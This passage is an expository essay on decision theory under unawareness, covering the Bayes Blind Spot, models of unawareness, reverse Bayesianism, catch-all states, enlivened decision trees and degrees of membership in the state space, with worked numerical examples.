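Their definition uses a rule of Richard Jeffrey's for evidence that changes the probabilities of some cells without making any of them certain. Each cell gets its new probability, and the states within it keep their old proportions:

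q(A) = Σ q(Eᵢ) p(A | Eᵢ),

where p is the prior, q is the posterior and the Eᵢ are the cells. The Blind Spot of p contains the distributions that no single use of this rule can produce, leaving out the case where each state has a cell of its own, since that would simply replace the prior. It doesn't include distributions that give positive probability to states the prior ruled out, which are unreachable for the reason already given.

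Shattuck and Wagner (2022), in *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot*, derive an easy test from the formula. The test uses the ratio of each state's new probability to its old one. States that share a cell have the same ratio, so if all the ratios are different, the new distribution is in the Blind Spot.

Suppose Ann gives rain, cloud and sun a probability of 1/3 each, while the true chances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ratios of the true chances to her probabilities are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, so the true chances are in her Blind Spot. Bob offers her a bet that pays her 4 if it rains but costs her 3 if it is cloudy and 12 if it is sunny.

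| What Ann learns | Rain | Cloud | Sun | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −3.67 |
| The chance of rain is 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| The chance of cloud is 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35 | −3.7 |
| The chance of sun is 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | −0.75 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The bet is a good one, but she refuses it whichever single chance she learns. Gyenis, Rédei and Wroński (2026), in *Uncountably many conditionally inaccessible decisions exist in every finite probability space*, prove that some decision goes wrong in this way whenever there are at least three states and the true chances are in the Blind Spot. They also prove that in such a case the person, like Ann, would have decided wrongly before learning anything, so the partial information doesn't turn a right decision into a wrong one.

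For any prior on a finite list, a distribution drawn at random is in the Blind Spot with probability 1. Shattuck and Wagner prove similar results for infinite lists, and for distributions that cannot be reached from any prior in an infinite sequence. This is less alarming than it sounds. A distribution is reachable only if two ratios match exactly, but if they nearly match, a reachable distribution is close by, and only close decisions will go wrong. The limit also applies only to a single step. Ann could reach the true chances in two steps by moving rain to 0.5 and then sun to 0.1, though a chance of 0.5 for rain would be false information.

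The Blind Spot thus limits a person who has thought of every possibility. Ann lists all three kinds of weather and goes wrong only because her prior fixes the relative probabilities of the kinds she hasn't learned about.

### Why a standard state space has no room for unawareness

An outside observer can't represent the walker's unawareness with Aumann's definition of knowledge, which uses a partition of the possible states, because anyone who doesn't know something in that model knows that she doesn't know it. Someone who has never thought of gales doesn't know that she doesn't know whether there will be one.

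Suppose we drop the requirement that her information form a partition. There are two states, gale and calm. If a gale blows, she notices it. If it is calm, the idea of a gale never occurs to her, and she rules out neither state. In the calm state she doesn't know that there is a gale. She also doesn't know that she doesn't know, because she can't rule out the gale state, in which she would know. Lacking knowledge at both levels looks like unawareness.

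In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that no model of this kind succeeds. Let K(E) be the event that she knows E, let U(E) be the event that she is unaware of E, and let ¬ mean "not". They proposed three axioms.

- *Plausibility*: if she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. In symbols, U(E) is contained in both ¬K(E) and ¬K(¬K(E)).
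- *KU introspection*: she never knows that she is unaware of E. K(U(E)) is empty.
- *AU introspection*: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. U(E) is contained in U(U(E)).

If she also always knows the event Ω, which contains every state and so can't be false, she can't be unaware of anything.

1. Suppose that in some state she is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U(E) there.
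2. Apply plausibility to U(E). In that state, she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, she doesn't know U(E) in any state, so "she doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state. It is the event Ω.
4. So by step 2 she doesn't know Ω, which contradicts the assumption.

We could let her fail to know Ω, but that is hardly better, because she would then know nothing if she were unaware of even one thing. If knowing an event means knowing whatever follows from it, she can't know any event without knowing Ω, because Ω follows from every event.

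The gale example breaks the third axiom because, in the model, she has an opinion about her own unawareness of gales. "She is unaware of the gale" is true only in the calm state, and she never knows it because she never rules out the gale state. So "She doesn't know that she is unaware of the gale" is true in both states, and she knows it in both.

A state space doesn't distinguish between trivial truths. "It will rain or it won't" and "there will be a gale or there won't" both contain every state, so they are the same event. Since the walker knows the first, in the model she also knows the second.

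In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper separated the two by using several state spaces, ordered from poor to rich. In our example, the richest space describes rain and wind and has four states. Two poorer spaces, one describing only rain and the other only wind, have two states each. The poorest space describes neither. Each state of a richer space has an image in every poorer space, which we find by deleting the details that the poorer space doesn't describe.

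Suppose there is both rain and a gale. The true state is in the richest space, but the walker considers only "rain" and "dry" possible, and both are states in the space that describes only rain. "There is a gale or there isn't" is true in the spaces that describe wind. It can't be expressed in her space, so it is neither true nor false there, and she doesn't know it. This blocks step 3 of the proof. "She doesn't know that she is unaware of gales" is true in every state that describes wind but not in states that leave wind out, and she can know the event that contains every state without knowing this smaller one.

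This model represents the walker's limits, but only someone who has thought of gales can write it down. Bob could use it to decide whether to mention the wind to Ann. In *Learning and Discovery*, Grant and Quiggin (2006) acknowledge that their model, in which an agent's state space is a coarser version of a richer one, takes the viewpoint of an outside observer with unlimited reasoning ability. In one of their examples, a physicist fires electrons at a thin metal sheet and expects them either to pass through or to be absorbed. The observer's tree has a third branch, on which the metal emits gamma rays. If it doesn't emit any, the physicist never learns that it could have.

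People can also discover a possibility without new data. Grant and Quiggin describe an economist who studies the errors of her growth model, sees that Hong Kong grew much faster than predicted, and thinks of openness to trade as a possible explanation. An observer who had already considered every possible model would learn nothing from the same numbers.

### Changing the probabilities after a discovery

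When the walker does think of something new, she needs new probabilities. The economist G. L. S. Shackle used this as an argument against probability. He objected that adding a sixth hypothesis to a list of five forces down the probabilities of the others, although nothing has counted against them (reported in Svetlova and van Elst 2012, *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*).

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø answered in 2013 with a rule they call *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the old probabilities may fall but must keep their proportions. If s and t are two of the old states, p is the old distribution and p′ the new one, then

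p′(s) / p′(t) = p(s) / p(t).

Suppose the walker gave rain a probability of 0.3 and dry weather 0.7, and then thinks of snow. If she gives snow 0.1, she multiplies the other two probabilities by 0.9.

| | Rain | Dry | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3 | 0.7 | not listed |
| After | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.1 |

The ratio of rain to dry is still 3 to 7. If she then learns that it won't snow, ordinary conditioning returns her probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, which is how the rule got its name. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from the assumption that a discovery doesn't change how a person ranks bets among the old states. The rule doesn't determine the 0.1 she assigns to snow.

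A discovery can also divide old states instead of adding new ones, as the choice of fluid did in the crown problem. If the walker thinks of gales, rain keeps its total probability of 0.3, which she splits between rain with a gale and rain without one.

An example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani shows why this difference matters. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side of such coins always shows a lion. You therefore give heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then you discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay at 0.5, but "lion" must fall below 0.5, so the ratio of heads to "lion" has to change. You can't preserve every old ratio, because you had treated "tails" and "lion" as the same event and now have to distinguish them.

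| | Heads | Lion | Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonehenge added as a new state | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Tails divided in two | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Only the second line is sensible for a fair coin, but the old model had a single state that could have been called either "tails" or "lion". Which line to use depends on what you meant by that state, and you can't work that out from anything in the model, including its probabilities.

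Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson raise a different objection with an example. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would work late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then someone points out that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. An affair now seems much less likely relative to friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses he had already considered has changed.

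One can defend part of the rule by applying it to what he believed before that evening. Suppose he gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and friendship 0.9, and thought such a secret visit had a probability of 0.5 in an affair and 0.01 between friends. After seeing the visit, his probability of an affair is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 0.85. If he had thought of the party, he might have given friends a 0.2 chance of planning one, and a secret visit a probability of 0.5 if they were planning one. The visit would then have had a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108 between friends. With the same starting probabilities, his probability of an affair would now be only about 0.34.

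So he keeps the old ratio if he goes back to his earlier opinions, changes the likelihoods and conditions on the evidence again. But Karni and Vierø's rule applies to his present opinions, for which the ratio does change. The repair also assumes that he remembers his opinions from before he had the evidence, and that the discovery gives him no reason to revise them.

Binmore allows more than any such rule does. He holds that if a person has examined everything in advance, a new state space gives her no reason to change her mind about which of two events is more likely. But if she hasn't, she may have a moment of discovery like Archimedes's, "after which anything might happen".

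### A state for everything else

A person can add one last state, called "none of the above", without waiting for a discovery. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, quote Machina's remark that the consequence of such a state is bound to be very ill-defined. To use the state, she needs a probability for it, a utility for each act in it and a likelihood for each piece of evidence. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed putting a probability distribution on the payoffs. In later work, Karni and Vierø gave the unknown consequence its own utility, which can express fear or excitement about it.

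The likelihood is the hardest part to supply. Suppose Ann had given 1% to "something else" and split the rest equally between her coin having a 60% and a 99% chance of heads. If by "something else" she means a coin with some other fixed chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, then 80 heads in 100 tosses are about 940 times as probable under it as under the 60% hypothesis. Her 1% rises to about 95%. The extra state lets her recognize that her two original hypotheses are probably wrong, and it also gives her a good estimate of the coin's chance of heads.

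But it could do this only because she had described it. "A coin with some other chance of heads" is an ordinary hypothesis about a family of coins, and it wouldn't help much against a coin-tosser who had learned to control the result and was following a pattern. A state that meant "whatever I haven't thought of" wouldn't specify a probability for 80 heads, so Bayes' rule couldn't use it. A catch-all reserves probability for what the observer hasn't thought of without describing it. Once she describes what is in the catch-all, she has begun to list new possibilities.

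Analysts sometimes hide this problem by putting their own knowledge into someone else's prior. In a 2005 model of American inflation policy, Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent treated the central bank as a Bayesian choosing, from 1960 on, among three theories of the economy. Economists hadn't developed two of the theories by 1960, so the model gave each a probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski suggest the two theories belonged in a residual state. Giving them a positive probability let the model's central bank learn about them by conditioning, although the real bank couldn't consider them until somebody had thought of them.

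### Trees that grow

Hammond thinks it unreasonable to suppose that anyone, even an analyst, has a single list large enough to include every model a person might ever use. He instead describes *enlivened* decision trees, which grow in ways that nobody can fully model in advance. His main example is Odysseus, whose route home passes the island of the Sirens.

| Who uses the tree | What it adds | Best plan |
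|---|---|---|
| Earlier sailors | sail near the island or avoid it | sail near it and get home early |
| A sailor who knows about the Sirens | their song, which no one has resisted | avoid the island and get home late |
| Odysseus, after Kirke's first advice | wax for everyone's ears | sail near it and get home early |
| Odysseus, after her final advice | tying him to the mast with his ears open | hear the song and get home early |

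Each tree is an ordinary decision problem, and each recommendation is correct for the tree it comes from. The earlier sailors died even though they maximized expected utility. Kirke, a sorceress, keeps adding states to Odysseus's list, so he isn't learning which state on a fixed list is true.

Even a tree that nobody enlivens may be too big to analyze, so Hammond also lets people cut off branches. At each cut, the person writes down her estimate of the value she would have found by analyzing the missing branch in full. She then works backwards from the ends of the tree as usual. After acting, she discards the branches she didn't take, adds whatever detail she can to what is left, and decides again. A sailor who had heard that ships disappear near the island, but not why, could cut the tree there and write 4. If getting home late is worth 6, he would avoid the island.

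Chess programs have used such numbers with great success. One method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, estimates the value of a position by playing many partly random games from it. This works because the rules are programmed in, so the program can generate branches it hasn't examined. The sailor can't simulate the Sirens, so his 4 has to come from experience with other unexplained dangers, if he has any such experience.

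A cut marks a limit that the person knows about, the point where her analysis stopped, so it represents something about her that Savage's table doesn't. But the earlier sailors had no reason to make a cut, because they thought they knew what lay beyond the island and wrote "home early" at the end of that branch. The sequence of four trees shows what they were missing, but only someone who has the last tree can put the trees in order.

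### States that only partly belong

Dominitz and Manski give each state s a *degree of membership* in the state space, μ(s), between 0 and 1, whereas in the standard theory a state is either in the space or not. They take the term from fuzzy set theory. They also include a residual state r for whatever has no label. Degrees of membership needn't add up to 1, so a person can raise one without lowering the others, which would have met Shackle's complaint.

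Memberships make less difference than one might expect if the walker uses them as weights. Suppose she gives rain a membership of 0.5 and dry weather 1. With her original utilities, taking the umbrella scores 0.5 × 6 + 1 × 6 = 9 and leaving it scores 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10, so she leaves it. Dividing the weights by their total gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, which lead to the same decision. Dominitz and Manski point out that this conversion works whenever the weights have a finite sum.

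The new weights matter more under the *minimax regret* rule, which doesn't use probabilities. The regret of an act in a state is how much worse it does there than the best act, and the rule is to choose the act whose largest regret is smallest. Leaving the umbrella has a regret of 6 in rain, and taking it has a regret of 4 in dry weather, so under the ordinary rule she should take it. Multiplying the regrets by membership makes them 3 and 4, so she should leave it.

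She doesn't have to state a utility for the residual state, only bounds on the difference between the acts. Suppose she gives r a membership of 0.5 and thinks that in unforeseen weather, taking the umbrella would give between 0 and 10 more utility than leaving it. If she adds up weighted utilities, the residual state contributes between 0 and 5 in favour of taking it. Leaving it was ahead by only 1, so she can't rank the acts. Under minimax regret, the largest weighted regret is now 5 for leaving it and 4 for taking it, so she takes it. Dominitz and Manski see the *precautionary principle*, which favours options that are safe from unpleasant surprises, as a case of this reasoning.

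This describes a person's knowledge of her own ignorance better than a probability does, since she can say that her list may be incomplete without pretending to know the odds. It still only allows for missing possibilities, without identifying them. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to choose μ(r), and plan to test whether decision-makers find the idea useful. Setting the bounds also requires some knowledge of what the residual state contains. The walker assumed that an umbrella could do no harm in weather she hadn't thought of, but in a strong enough gale it could pull her off her feet.
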